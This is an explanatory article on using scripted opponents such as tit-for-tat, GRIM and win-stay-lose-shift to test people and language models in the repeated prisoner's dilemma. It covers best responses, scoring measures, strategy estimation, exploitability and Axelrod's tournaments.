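# Scripted opponents in repeated games: testing agents for reciprocity and exploitability

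## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the scripts used as opponents

A scripted opponent, or script, is a player whose moves follow a rule that a researcher fixed before the game began. The rule can be as simple as "defect every time", or it can react to the other player's moves. Researchers use scripts in repeated games to test the other player, called the subject, over many rounds with the same partner. They look at how readily the subject cooperates, whether it retaliates after a betrayal, whether it returns to cooperating afterwards, and whether it exploits a partner that never retaliates. Early subjects were people, and many recent ones are language models.

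Most of this work uses one game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). The usual points are these, with the subject's points first in each cell:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Subject plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Subject plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T (temptation) is the 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is the 3 for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is the 1 for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) is the 0 for cooperating with a defector. The four outcomes of a round, or states, are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the subject's move written first.

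In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, D earns 5 and C earns 3. If the partner defects, D earns 1 and C earns 0. Two players who reason this way therefore get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The same problem arises with any numbers where T > R > P > S. Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that in a repeated game steady cooperation earns more than taking turns defecting. With the points above, players who took turns would average 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

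### Known and unknown endings

Repetition changes the argument because a player can respond later to a partner's defection. How much it changes depends on which of two designs experimenters use to end the game.

One way to end a repeated game is to announce the last round. In a game of exactly ten rounds, nobody can respond to a defection in round ten, so defecting scores higher there against any partner. A player who expects the partner to see this too has no later cooperation to protect in round nine, so defecting is better there as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. Its first step holds against every partner, but the later steps assume that the partner reasons the same way, which a script does not do.

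The other design keeps the last round uncertain. After each round the game goes on with a fixed continuation probability δ, so a defection always risks a later response. The average game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is ten rounds at δ = 0.9 and four at 0.75. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used both values and also 0.25, where most games end after one round. They stopped every match at 30 rounds, a limit that about 5% of games reach at δ = 0.9.

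How a prompt describes the end of the game can change a language model's play, but does not always. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models released in 2024 and 2025 play one another over ten rounds. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting in the last round of each of its games and in no earlier one. The other four still cooperated in the last round, although defecting would have raised their payoff and their opponent could not have retaliated.

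Pal and his co-authors write *w* for the chance that the game ends after a round, but Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton, in their 1981 article, use it for the chance that the game continues. A high *w* therefore means a short game in the first paper and a long one in the second.

### The common scripts

Some scripts don't respond to the subject's moves. ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. RANDOM cooperates with a fixed probability, which is one half unless the tester picks another value.

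Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the subject's previous move. Suspicious TFT follows the same rule but defects in the first round. Generous TFT follows TFT but sometimes answers a defection with cooperation, which can stop a single defection from setting off a long exchange of retaliation. The version that Payne and Alloui-Cros programmed does this 10% of the time.

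GRIM cooperates until the subject defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay-lose-shift, sometimes called Pavlov, opens with C, repeats its previous move after scoring 5 or 3, and switches after scoring 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round and defects whenever their moves differed.

Words like "forgiving" and "suspicious" label branches in the scripts' rules. The scripts do not model the subject.

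The table shows how six of them answer a subject that plays C, D, C, C, D, C.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Subject's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | C | D | C | C | D | C | |
| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C | C | 22 |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D | D | D | 2 |
| TFT | C | C | D | C | C | D | 16 |
| Suspicious TFT | D | C | D | C | C | D | 13 |
| GRIM | C | C | D | D | D | D | 9 |
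| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | D | C | 12 |

Generous TFT has no single row because it chooses some moves at random. It would match the TFT row in 81% of games. In the other 19%, it would play an extra C in round three, round six, or both.

GRIM and win-stay-lose-shift play the same moves for the first five rounds here. They differ in round six because the subject defects for the second time in round five, when both scripts are already defecting. Win-stay-lose-shift earns 1 from that round and switches back to C, while GRIM keeps defecting. The subject's own play therefore determines how much of a script's rule can be observed. Had the subject cooperated in all six rounds, ALLC, TFT, generous TFT, GRIM and win-stay-lose-shift would all have played C every time, and the tester could not have told from that game whether the subject treats them differently.

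### Axelrod's tournaments

These strategies are well known largely because of two computer tournaments that Axelrod, a political scientist, ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, whose entrants were mainly experts in game theory. Fourteen programs and RANDOM played one another, and copies of themselves, for 200 rounds a match. TFT, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won with an average of 504 points a match, where steady mutual cooperation would have given 600. RANDOM came last with 276. Axelrod published the results and invited a larger field that included readers of computer hobby magazines, and TFT won again among 63 programs. He attributed its success to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Testers still describe subjects in similar terms.

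Axelrod also changed how matches ended in his second tournament. He told entrants that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes the median length 200 rounds. He then drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His report lists only four (63, 77, 151 and 308). In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) worked out from the reported average that the fifth must have been 156.

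In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out that others had studied TFT before 1980, including Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah in their book on the game. They also argue that TFT's victory in the first tournament depended on the contest's design. TFT can never outscore the partner it is playing, so ranking the programs by matches won puts it last. When they replayed the tournament's scores as a two-stage contest, over all 756,756 ways of splitting the fifteen programs into three groups of five, TFT won 11% of the time and a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%.

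The second tournament's result holds up better when the field is unchanged. Knight and his co-authors reran the tournament 25,000 times from the surviving code, and TFT won about 63% of the reruns. When they expanded the field to 272 strategies by adding 209 that Axelrod never had, the best of his original entries finished sixteenth, and it was not TFT. I think this is a reason not to treat TFT as the model of good play that a subject ought to match. Its rank hardly matters for its use as a test partner, because the tester needs a rule simple enough to state exactly.

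### Why testers use scripts

A script gives every subject a partner that follows the same rule. Affonso (2026), who tested 25 language models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives this as a main reason for including fixed opponents, arguing that if two models behave differently against TFT, the difference cannot come from a partner that adapted to one model and not the other. However, only ALLC and ALLD make the same moves against every subject. TFT treats a subject that defects early much more harshly than one that never defects, and RANDOM gives each subject a different sequence unless the tester reuses the same random draws.

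The tester also knows the script's rule. If GRIM defects in round six, the tester knows why, whereas a researcher would have to guess why a human partner or another language model did so. Knowing the rule lets the tester work out the most that any subject could have earned against GRIM and compare the subject's score with that maximum.

A script can also play thousands of matches at almost no expense, because there is no second participant to pay and no second model to query. But a script never revises its rule, no matter how the subject plays, and it is disputed whether such a partner resembles anyone the subject would meet outside the laboratory.

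### One name, several programs

All of these advantages assume that the reader of a result knows which rule the script followed. The name alone does not settle that.

Payne and Alloui-Cros list an opponent called Prober and say it is "sometimes called Tit for Two Tats". Prober opens with C, D, C. If the subject answers the D with a defection, Prober defects for the rest of the match. If the subject keeps cooperating, Prober switches to TFT. Other authors use the name Tit for Two Tats for a strategy that defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Against a subject that always cooperates, Prober defects in round two, while Tit for Two Tats never defects. A reader who treated the two names as equivalent would therefore misread scores against either strategy.

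Affonso's battery of thirteen prisoner's dilemma scripts includes overlapping strategies. It lists TFT ("cooperate in round 1, then copy opponent's previous action") and, separately, "mirror", which copies the opponent's last action. The description of mirror does not give its first move. If mirror opens with C it is TFT, and if it opens with D it is suspicious TFT, which is also on the list. Reverse TFT and "anti-mirror" also overlap, since both do the opposite of the opponent's last action. An average over all thirteen scripts therefore gives extra weight to copying and to doing the opposite. Affonso also calls the opponents deterministic, although RANDOM and generous TFT both use randomness.

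A script's first move is easy to lose track of because it may be set outside the script's own code. In the oldest surviving TFT program, the Fortran code that Knight and his co-authors recovered only returns the opponent's previous move. The tournament program supplies the starting value that produces the opening C. Strictly, then, the recovered code is mirror, and it would play suspicious TFT if the tournament program supplied a D instead. Against a subject that plays TFT, that change would replace steady cooperation at 3 points a round with an endless alternation of CD and DC, which averages 2.5.

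Scripts with the same name can also have different parameters. Payne and Alloui-Cros set generous TFT to overlook 10% of defections, as did Affonso, while one of the tournaments that Knight and colleagues ran has a version that overlooks 33%. After the opening, a subject that defects in every round would average 1.4 points a round against the first version and about 2.3 against the second. Defecting is much more tempting against the more generous script, so a model that looks restrained against one might not look so against the other. Implementations of a published rule can differ too. The largest tournament in Knight and colleagues' paper includes both "Gradual" and "Original Gradual", two versions of a strategy that answers each new defection with a longer run of punishment, and they finished fourteenth and ninth respectively.

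Ordinary bugs in a script can also affect results. Champion, which came second in Axelrod's published ranking, keeps a running count of how often its partner has cooperated. The surviving code never resets that count at the start of a match, so it could carry over from one opponent to the next. With the bug corrected, Champion came twelfth. Knight and colleagues cannot tell whether the error affected the 1980 results, because the final tournament program has not survived. The same error can occur whenever one copy of a script plays many subjects.

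The best remedy so far is shared code. *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) introduced the Axelrod-Python library, a large set of strategies as open-source programs. The library's *Overview of strategies* matches the entries of the first tournament to their names in the code and includes a call for contributions of any that are missing. The source code of that tournament is lost, so contributors have to work from the published descriptions. Current tests are easier to document. A paper that gives the script's first move, probabilities and code leaves little to guess, while one that gives only "generous TFT" leaves open a possible score difference of almost a point a round.

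## Best responses to each script and what the scores measure

The best response to a script is the strategy that earns a subject the most against it, and it varies greatly between scripts. In a long game, cooperating in every round is the best response to TFT but the worst possible response to ALLD.

### Scripts that ignore the subject

ALLC, ALLD and RANDOM ignore the subject's moves, so a defection does not affect their later moves. If RANDOM cooperates with probability p, D earns an average of 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p points a round and C earns 3p, so D earns 1 + p more. The same formula gives a gain of 2 points against ALLC (p = 1) and 1 point against ALLD (p = 0). The best response to all three scripts is therefore to defect in every round, however long the game.

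The more often a random partner cooperates, the more the subject gains by defecting. This matters for tests that treat RANDOM as hostile at low p and friendly at high p. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) ran such a test on three language models, which were told to get the highest possible number of points in the long run. The models mostly cooperated more as p rose. Each extra C lost them points against RANDOM, though the same pattern with a human partner would look like sensible reciprocity.

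### Tit-for-tat and GRIM

TFT and GRIM respond to the subject's moves, so a defection that gains points now can lose points later. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and TFT is about to cooperate.

A subject that defects once against TFT and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points in the current round. If there is a next round, TFT defects and the subject, cooperating again, earns 0 instead of 3. The next round happens with probability δ, so the expected loss is 3δ. Steady cooperation is at least as good when 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

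A subject that defects for good also gains 2 at once, and then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The expected loss is 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain when δ ≥ 1/2. Cooperation has to do at least as well as both plans, so it is a best response to TFT when the continuation probability δ is at least 2/3. No other plan needs checking, because TFT's next move depends only on the subject's last one. A subject that has found the best move for each of TFT's two possible moves therefore has no reason to change it later.

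The best response to TFT is to alternate, starting with D, when δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to defect throughout when δ is below 1/4. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran their shortest games at exactly δ = 1/4, where both strategies earn an expected 5.33 points and steady cooperation earns 4.

GRIM never cooperates again after the first defection, so the subject's best response from then on is to defect too. Cooperation therefore only has to be compared with permanent defection, and the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played GPT-5.2, gives the same formula. Its payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 put the threshold at 0.35, well below the game's continuation probability of 0.8.

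In general, always cooperating is a best response to TFT when δ is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With the 2026 experiment's payoffs, the first fraction is 0.35 and the second is 0.23, so TFT and GRIM share the threshold of 0.35. With the usual 5, 3, 1, 0 points, the threshold is 2/3 for TFT and 1/2 for GRIM, because alternating between defection and cooperation against TFT scores fairly well under those payoffs.

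The more forgiving a script is, the longer the game must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. Generous TFT forgives a share g of defections, so a single defection lowers the subject's later payoff by only 3δ(1 − g) in expectation, and cooperation is best when δ ≥ 2/(3(1 − g)). With g at 10% the threshold is 0.74. With g at 33%, as in one of the tournaments that Knight and his co-authors ran, it is 0.995, which means games averaging 200 rounds, so a subject that defects against that version in a game of ordinary length is playing well.

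Permanent defection is the best response to win-stay-lose-shift at any continuation probability below 1. If the subject defects in every round, the script cooperates, loses, switches to D, earns 1, and switches back to C. The subject earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages the same 3 points as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first. The tie in averages again depends on these payoffs. If the reward for mutual cooperation were any higher, cooperation would be the better response in long enough games.

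### Ten known rounds

Many tests tell the agent how many rounds there will be, which makes defecting (D) the best move in the last round against every script. Four simple plans score as follows in a game announced as ten rounds.

| Script | Always C | C, then D in round ten | Alternating, D first | Always D | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 32 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| ALLD | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
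| RANDOM (p = ½, average) | 15 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 30 | 30 |
| TFT | 30 | 32 | 25 | 14 | 32 |
| Suspicious TFT | 27 | 29 | 21 | 10 | 29 |
| GRIM | 30 | 32 | 9 | 14 | 32 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 30 | 32 | 23 | 30 | 32 |

Against TFT, a subject that cooperates nine times and defects in round ten reaches the maximum of 32. Defecting earlier does not help, because any defection before the last round gains 2 and then loses 3 in the next. Defecting from round one, the strategy backward induction produces, is therefore a poor choice against TFT.

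Suspicious TFT opens with a defection, but the best response is still to cooperate in round two. Copying the defection would keep both players defecting or, at best, alternating.

Total scores can hide opposite behavior. Summed over all seven scripts in the table, a subject that always cooperates earns 162 points and one that always defects earns 158. Without GRIM, the order reverses, with totals of 132 and 144. Because a ranking by total points depends heavily on which scripts the tester included, it is better to report points script by script, beside the maximum for each.

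### What the subject does not know

These maxima assume that the subject knows its partner's rule, but in most tests it has to guess. ALLC, TFT and GRIM make identical moves while both players cooperate, so the subject can tell them apart only by defecting and watching how the partner responds.

With δ = 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30 expected points against ALLC, TFT or GRIM. One test defection followed by a return to cooperation loses 0.7 points against TFT and at least 16 against GRIM. Against ALLC, a test defection can show the subject that it can keep defecting and earn nearly 50 points. A subject that never tests ALLC may be generous or may be unwilling to risk meeting GRIM, and its moves are the same in either case.

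Payne and Alloui-Cros built this guessing into their "Bayesian" opponent, a script that keeps a probability for each of TFT, GRIM, ALLC and ALLD, updates these after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely one. If the script and its partner have both always cooperated, the evidence cannot change the script's relative odds on TFT, GRIM and ALLC.

### Which states each script produces

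The tester can observe how a subject reacts to a state only if that state occurs and another round follows it.

| Script | Subject always plays C | Subject always plays D | Subject varies its moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | CC | DC | CC, DC |
| ALLD | CD | DD | CD, DD |
| RANDOM | CC, CD | DC, DD | all four |
| TFT | CC | DC once, then DD | all four |
| GRIM | CC | DC once, then DD | all four, but DC only once and no CC after it |
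| Win-stay-lose-shift | CC | DC and DD in turn | all four |

ALLD never produces CC or DC, so games against it cannot show whether a subject would return cooperation. ALLC never produces CD or DD, so it cannot show retaliation. A subject that always cooperates with TFT produces only CC. Even a subject that earns the maximum of 32 over ten rounds makes all nine of its later decisions after CC, so good play against TFT reveals little about how a subject would treat a defector.

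RANDOM is the most informative of the six, which is probably why Fontana and colleagues chose it. It leads to all four states as long as the subject varies its moves. But it never rewards cooperation, and a subject that works this out will always defect, so CC and CD will no longer occur. The value of p matters too, because at p = 0.9 the partner defects about ten times in 100 rounds, so any estimate of retaliation from one game rests on about ten decisions.

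### Four-state profiles

If a subject's choice depends only on the previous round, its strategy consists of an opening move and a probability of cooperating after each of the four states. These four probabilities are its conditional cooperation profile. The common strategies have the following descriptions when they are the subjects, with their own move written first in each state.

| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
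|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous TFT (10%) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| GRIM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

TFT and GRIM differ only after DC, when the player has just defected against a cooperating partner. TFT then goes back to cooperating, while GRIM keeps defecting. GRIM and win-stay-lose-shift differ only after DD.

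The DC entry would help distinguish subjects that play TFT from those that play GRIM, but it is hard to observe for either. Neither defects first, so they reach DC only if the partner defects and then returns to cooperation while the subject is still punishing. ALLC, TFT, GRIM, generous TFT and win-stay-lose-shift never defect first either, so every round against them is CC. ALLD never cooperates. Matches against these six scripts therefore cannot show whether the subject plays TFT or GRIM, however many are run. Suspicious TFT can distinguish them in three rounds. It defects in round one and cooperates in round two while the subject retaliates, and in round three a TFT subject cooperates and a GRIM subject defects. RANDOM will usually distinguish them too, but more slowly.

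*Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) reports a related limit. It represents TFT and GRIM as tables of ten entries, which give the player's action in each internal state and the next state after each outcome. In simulations of 4,000 rounds each, only six of the ten entries could be identified from a player's moves. Changing any of the other four does not affect the moves, so more data of the same kind cannot identify them.

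People's profiles are rarely made up of zeros and ones. *Playing Against the Machine* cites work by Yves Breitmoser, who found that "semi-grim" strategies describe human play well when both players can see each other's moves. A semi-grim player cooperates with the same intermediate probability after being cheated (CD) as after cheating (DC). GRIM and win-stay-lose-shift always defect after either outcome.

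### Scores for forgiveness and retaliation

Papers seldom report all four numbers. Most use scores with everyday names, and the same name can stand for different calculations.

Affonso computes how often the subject cooperates after the partner cooperated (reciprocation) and after the partner defected (forgiveness). Affonso also lists a retaliation rate, the probability of defecting after the partner defected. This equals one minus the forgiveness rate, so retaliation and forgiveness are not separate evidence.

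Both TFT and GRIM score exactly zero on this measure of forgiveness, so a score of zero does not distinguish them. Affonso nevertheless reads rates near zero as a sign of a grim-trigger strategy, and places models that forgive 4 to 9% of defections close to TFT. By the profiles above, rates of 4 to 9% are nearer to generous TFT.

Forgiveness in this sense also pools CD with DD, so the same strategy can get very different scores against different partners. Against ALLD, a subject that plays win-stay-lose-shift alternates between C and D, starting with C. Over ten rounds, it cooperates in four of the nine rounds that follow a defection, a forgiveness rate of 44%. Against a partner that defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game, it responds to that defection by defecting until the game ends. Its forgiveness rate is then zero, and it exploits a partner that has gone back to cooperating.

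Fontana and colleagues use five scores, and some of them look further back than one round.

- *Nice* is 1 if the subject was not the first to defect, and 0 if it was.
- *Forgiving* weighs the defections that the subject forgave against its "penalties", the times when a partner that had defected came back to cooperation and the subject kept defecting.
- *Retaliatory* is the share of unprovoked defections by the partner that the subject answered at once with a defection of its own.
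- *Troublemaking* is the number of times the subject defected without provocation, divided by the number of rounds that followed a cooperative move by the partner.
- *Emulative* is the share of rounds after the first in which the subject copied the partner's previous move.

Suppose the partner plays C, D, C, C, and then any move in round five. A TFT subject plays C, C, D, C, C. A GRIM subject plays C, C, D, D, D, and so does a win-stay-lose-shift subject, because the two strategies differ only after mutual defection (DD), which has not occurred before round five.

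| Score | TFT subject | GRIM subject |
|---|---|---|
| Affonso: reciprocation | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Affonso: forgiveness | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Fontana: nice | 1 | 1 |
| Fontana: retaliatory | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Fontana: penalties within "forgiving" | 0 | 2 |
| Fontana: troublemaking | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Fontana: emulative | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The two subjects get the same score on Affonso's forgiveness measure but different reciprocation scores. The "penalties" in Fontana and colleagues' scheme also distinguish them, because they count what the subject does after DC. Fontana and colleagues can therefore call TFT forgiving, even though its forgiveness rate is zero by Affonso's definition.

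The troublemaking score can mislead because it counts any defection that follows a cooperative move by the opponent as unprovoked, even when the subject is still punishing an earlier defection. GRIM therefore looks like an aggressor, although it never defects first. A high score can come from a subject that is aggressive or from one that keeps punishing past defections. The "nice" score helps to tell them apart, but it covers only the first defection of the game.

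Some of these ratios are undefined at the extremes because their denominator is zero. Against ALLC, for example, there are no provocations, so retaliation cannot be calculated, and Fontana and colleagues leave such points out of their charts. They also show how a subject that chooses at random would score against the same partners. This baseline is useful because some of the scores change with p even when the subject ignores its partner.

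### Strategy frequency estimation

A tester can look for the known strategy that best accounts for all of a subject's moves, instead of scoring separate traits. The usual tool is the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011 for experiments with people.

The tester lists candidate strategies and works out what each would have played in every round, given the actual history up to that point. The method assumes that a subject follows its strategy with some probability β and slips otherwise. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) points out that this slip rate is fixed regardless of payoffs, so a slip that loses 3 points is treated as just as likely as one that loses nothing.

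Suppose β is 0.9, and the subject played C, C, D, C, C against the partner from the last example.

| Candidate | Moves it would have made | Matches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C, C, D, C, C | 5 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 |
| ALLC | C, C, C, C, C | 4 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C, C, D, D, C | 4 | 0.066 |
| GRIM | C, C, D, D, D | 3 | 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007 |
| ALLD | D, D, D, D, D | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 |

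These moves are 81 times as likely under TFT as under GRIM. With many subjects, the method finds the population shares πₖ, which add up to one, and the value of β that maximise the log-likelihood of the whole data set, Σᵢ ln(Σₖ πₖ Lᵢₖ), where Lᵢₖ is the likelihood of subject i's moves under strategy k. Fontana and colleagues use a variant that gives each game a score between 0 and 1 for every strategy. These scores need not add up to one, so a score of 0.4 for GRIM does not mean that 40% of games were GRIM.

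The method works well when the data contain enough variety and the list of candidate strategies includes the right ones. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) tested it for a different game, using simulated subjects whose strategies were known. In one treatment, the average estimates were 18.9, 28.1, 37.2 and 15.8%, against true shares of 18.8, 28.1, 37.5 and 15.6%. In another, the method had trouble recovering the shares, but the problem went away as noise fell.

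If both players cooperate in every round, ALLC, TFT, GRIM and win-stay-lose-shift have identical likelihoods, so the data cannot be used to distinguish them. *Playing Against the Machine* had this problem when people could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round. Both players cooperated in 83% of rounds, and the method classified 40% of the people as unconditional cooperators. The paper warns that, because so few games left the cooperative path, these estimates show that play is consistent with a strategy but do not cleanly separate conditional from unconditional cooperation.

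Leaving a strategy off the list causes a different kind of error. If TFT is removed from the table above, ALLC and win-stay-lose-shift tie for first place. The estimate would then be that the subject follows one of these, or some mixture, and slips about one time in five. The only sign of the mistake is a lower β, which is weak evidence because real players do slip. In the public goods experiment, the estimated β was between 0.82 and 0.89.

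Fontana and colleagues took their list of strategies from studies of people, where they say it covers more than 75% of the experimental samples. There is no particular reason to expect the same coverage for language models. The list omits Generous TFT, for example.

### Classifiers trained on known strategies

A newer approach trains a program to recognise strategies from examples. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, generated 10,000 artificial ten-round games. ALLC, ALLD, TFT and win-stay-lose-shift each played 2,500 of them against a random opponent, and some games had 5% of moves flipped. They trained several classifiers on these games and chose a neural network designed for sequences. On artificial test games with 5% noise, it reached an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false identifications, of 0.984 out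 of 1. The score fell to 0.83 when there were five strategies to choose from.

They then applied the network to games that language models had played against each other. These games are harder to classify than the training games. A random opponent takes a player through all four states, but two language models often settle into steady cooperation or steady defection, where several strategies make the same moves, as the table of states shows. Of the games that the network classified with high confidence, 24.4% fitted more than one strategy. The most common overlap was ALLD with TFT, followed by ALLC with both TFT and win-stay-lose-shift. The 0.984 score therefore comes from easier games than these.

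The program that assigned the labels apparently used looser rules than the printed ones. The printed rules require a TFT player to open with C and an ALLD player to defect in every round, so no game could satisfy both.

The way researchers count such ties can determine whether a model appears to reciprocate or simply repeat itself. Huynh and colleagues count a game with several labels once under each label. For three small open-weight models, this makes TFT the leading strategy, with 41% of labels. In a robustness check, they sort those models' games by rules alone, with one label per game, and find TFT in 0.5 to 2.5% of them. Much of the difference probably comes from all-cooperation and all-defection games, which the first method counts partly as TFT.

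Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that any strategy outside their four is classified as the nearest of them. Against a random partner, a player using GRIM, which is not one of the four, soon defects for good, and over ten rounds its record would probably look most like ALLD's. It would then be classified as an unconditional defector, even though it would have cooperated indefinitely with a partner that always cooperated.

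The rules-only check includes a category for games that fit no other category, and other tests could usefully copy this. Between 17 and 26% of the small models' games fell into that category.

### Exploitation and exploitability

Exploitation is the subject's gain from defecting on a partner that cooperates. ALLC is the cleanest test because it keeps cooperating, and each defection earns the subject 2 extra points. Exploitability is how much the subject can lose to an opponent that plays the best response to it.

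How much a script exploits others and how exploitable it is vary independently. ALLD exploits every cooperator it meets, and no opponent can hold it below 1 point a round. ALLC never exploits anyone, and an opponent playing its best response leaves it with 0. TFT neither exploits nor loses much, since the best response to it in a long game is to cooperate. Win-stay-lose-shift can exploit and be exploited. It keeps defecting against a partner who goes on cooperating, and a constant defector holds it to an average of half a point. The next section covers scripts that enforce unequal payoffs, which exploit their partners more subtly.

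The exact definition of exploitability comes from games such as poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) defines it as how far a player's result falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays the best response. The prisoner's dilemma has no such single value, and the opponent that earns the most is not always the one that does the most harm. With δ at 0.9, the best response to TFT is to cooperate, which leaves TFT with 3 points a round. ALLD earns less against TFT than a cooperator would, but leaves TFT with only about 1 point a round. A paper that reports exploitability in this game should therefore specify the opponent and the baseline used to measure the loss.

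Exploitability is an agent's largest loss against any possible opponent. Testing with scripts finds only the largest loss against the scripts on the list, so it gives a lower bound on exploitability, whichever definition of loss is used. The average loss across the scripts is usually lower still.

A subject can score well against ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM and win-stay-lose-shift and still be easy to exploit. For example, a subject that plays Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it cooperates throughout against every script but ALLD and earns 3 points a round. Against ALLD it cooperates twice before retaliating, and over ten rounds it earns 8 points, one fewer than TFT would. These results make it look almost as safe as TFT. But an opponent that alternates D and C never triggers retaliation. That opponent averages 4 points a round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation,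 while the subject averages 1.5. Payne and Alloui-Cros include an alternating script, so their line-up would have exposed this subject. Exposing a subject that let every third defection pass would take a different script.

The tester can instead look for the weakness directly. Timbers and colleagues note that if the subject's way of playing stays fixed, the opponent faces a single-player problem, and standard reinforcement learning can search for the best response. The search is small for a subject that reacts only to the last round, because an opponent of the same kind has just sixteen fixed rules to try (C or D after each of four states). But the tester needs the subject's full profile, including how it plays in states that ordinary play rarely reaches.

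A trained exploiter may not find the best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained neural networks to beat a frozen copy of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and describes the result as a lower bound because a better exploiter might exist. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) used two exploiters for each of its agents and also reported lower bounds.

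Timbers and colleagues show that measured exploitability depends heavily on the method used to exploit the player. In a simplified two-player poker game, they tested fixed strategies whose exact exploitability was known. Against a player that acted at random, their own method won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds a game, while an older poker-specific method won 5.69. Against a player that always called, the older method won 2.31 of a possible 2.33 and theirs won only 1.61. A tester using just one of the two methods would have underestimated the exploitability of one of these simple players by about a third.

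They also compared exploitability with ordinary match results. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, a strong program beat a trained agent by 0.72 a game. Opponents trained specifically against the agent won 4.46, summed over both seats, and its exact exploitability was 4.78. That made the agent slightly easier to exploit than a player choosing at random, which could not be inferred from the match result.

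Scripts avoid this kind of search. An exploiter has to learn by playing the subject, and when the subject is a language model, every practice round requires another query.

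## People playing against programmed partners

Psychologists and economists had people play the prisoner's dilemma against programs for decades before anyone tested a language model this way. They used programs mainly to control how the opponent played. David Messick, who studied a different kind of game with programs in 1967, used the term "noncontrol method" for experiments in which subjects play one another, because the experimenter cannot set how either player responds to the other.

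In 1971, Stuart Oskamp reviewed the early prisoner's dilemma experiments. According to March's (2019) summary of them in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, people's cooperation rose gradually with the fixed cooperation rate of unconditional programs. People cooperated much more with programs that responded to their moves, such as tit-for-tat, than with unconditional programs or with each other.

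People lost money by cooperating more with an unconditional program, but a subject who does not know the program's rule may suspect that its cooperation depends on their own. TFT's advantage over human partners is easier to explain, since TFT rewards every cooperative move in the next round and few people do so reliably.

The early experiments revealed little about scripts that copy only some of the time, which *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* examined. If a script copies the subject's last move with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, then with the usual points a subject who always cooperates averages 3p a round and one who always defects averages 5 − 4p. Steady cooperation therefore earns more than steady defection when p is above 5/7. Alternating C and D does better than both when p is between 2/3 and 4/5, so steady cooperation is the best response only when p is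 above 4/5.

### An announced chance of meeting tit-for-tat

Backward induction predicts defection throughout a game of known length, yet people often cooperate in such games until near the end. In 1982, David Kreps and colleagues proposed that this happens because early cooperation can be the selfish choice for a player who thinks the partner might play tit-for-tat.

Suppose the partner in a ten-round game plays TFT with probability q and otherwise always defects. A player can open with C, keep cooperating as long as the partner does, and defect in round ten. This plan earns 32 points against TFT and 9 against the defector, while constant defection earns 14 and 10. The cooperative plan has the higher expected score when 18q > 1 − q, or when q is above 1/19 (about 5%). A selfish partner who sees this has a reason to imitate TFT until late in the game, which makes early cooperation even safer.

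In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) gave subjects a known chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. According to March, a higher chance made subjects expect more cooperation and cooperate more themselves. Subjects with a 50% chance cooperated more than those in sessions without computers, whether those subjects kept one partner or kept changing partners.

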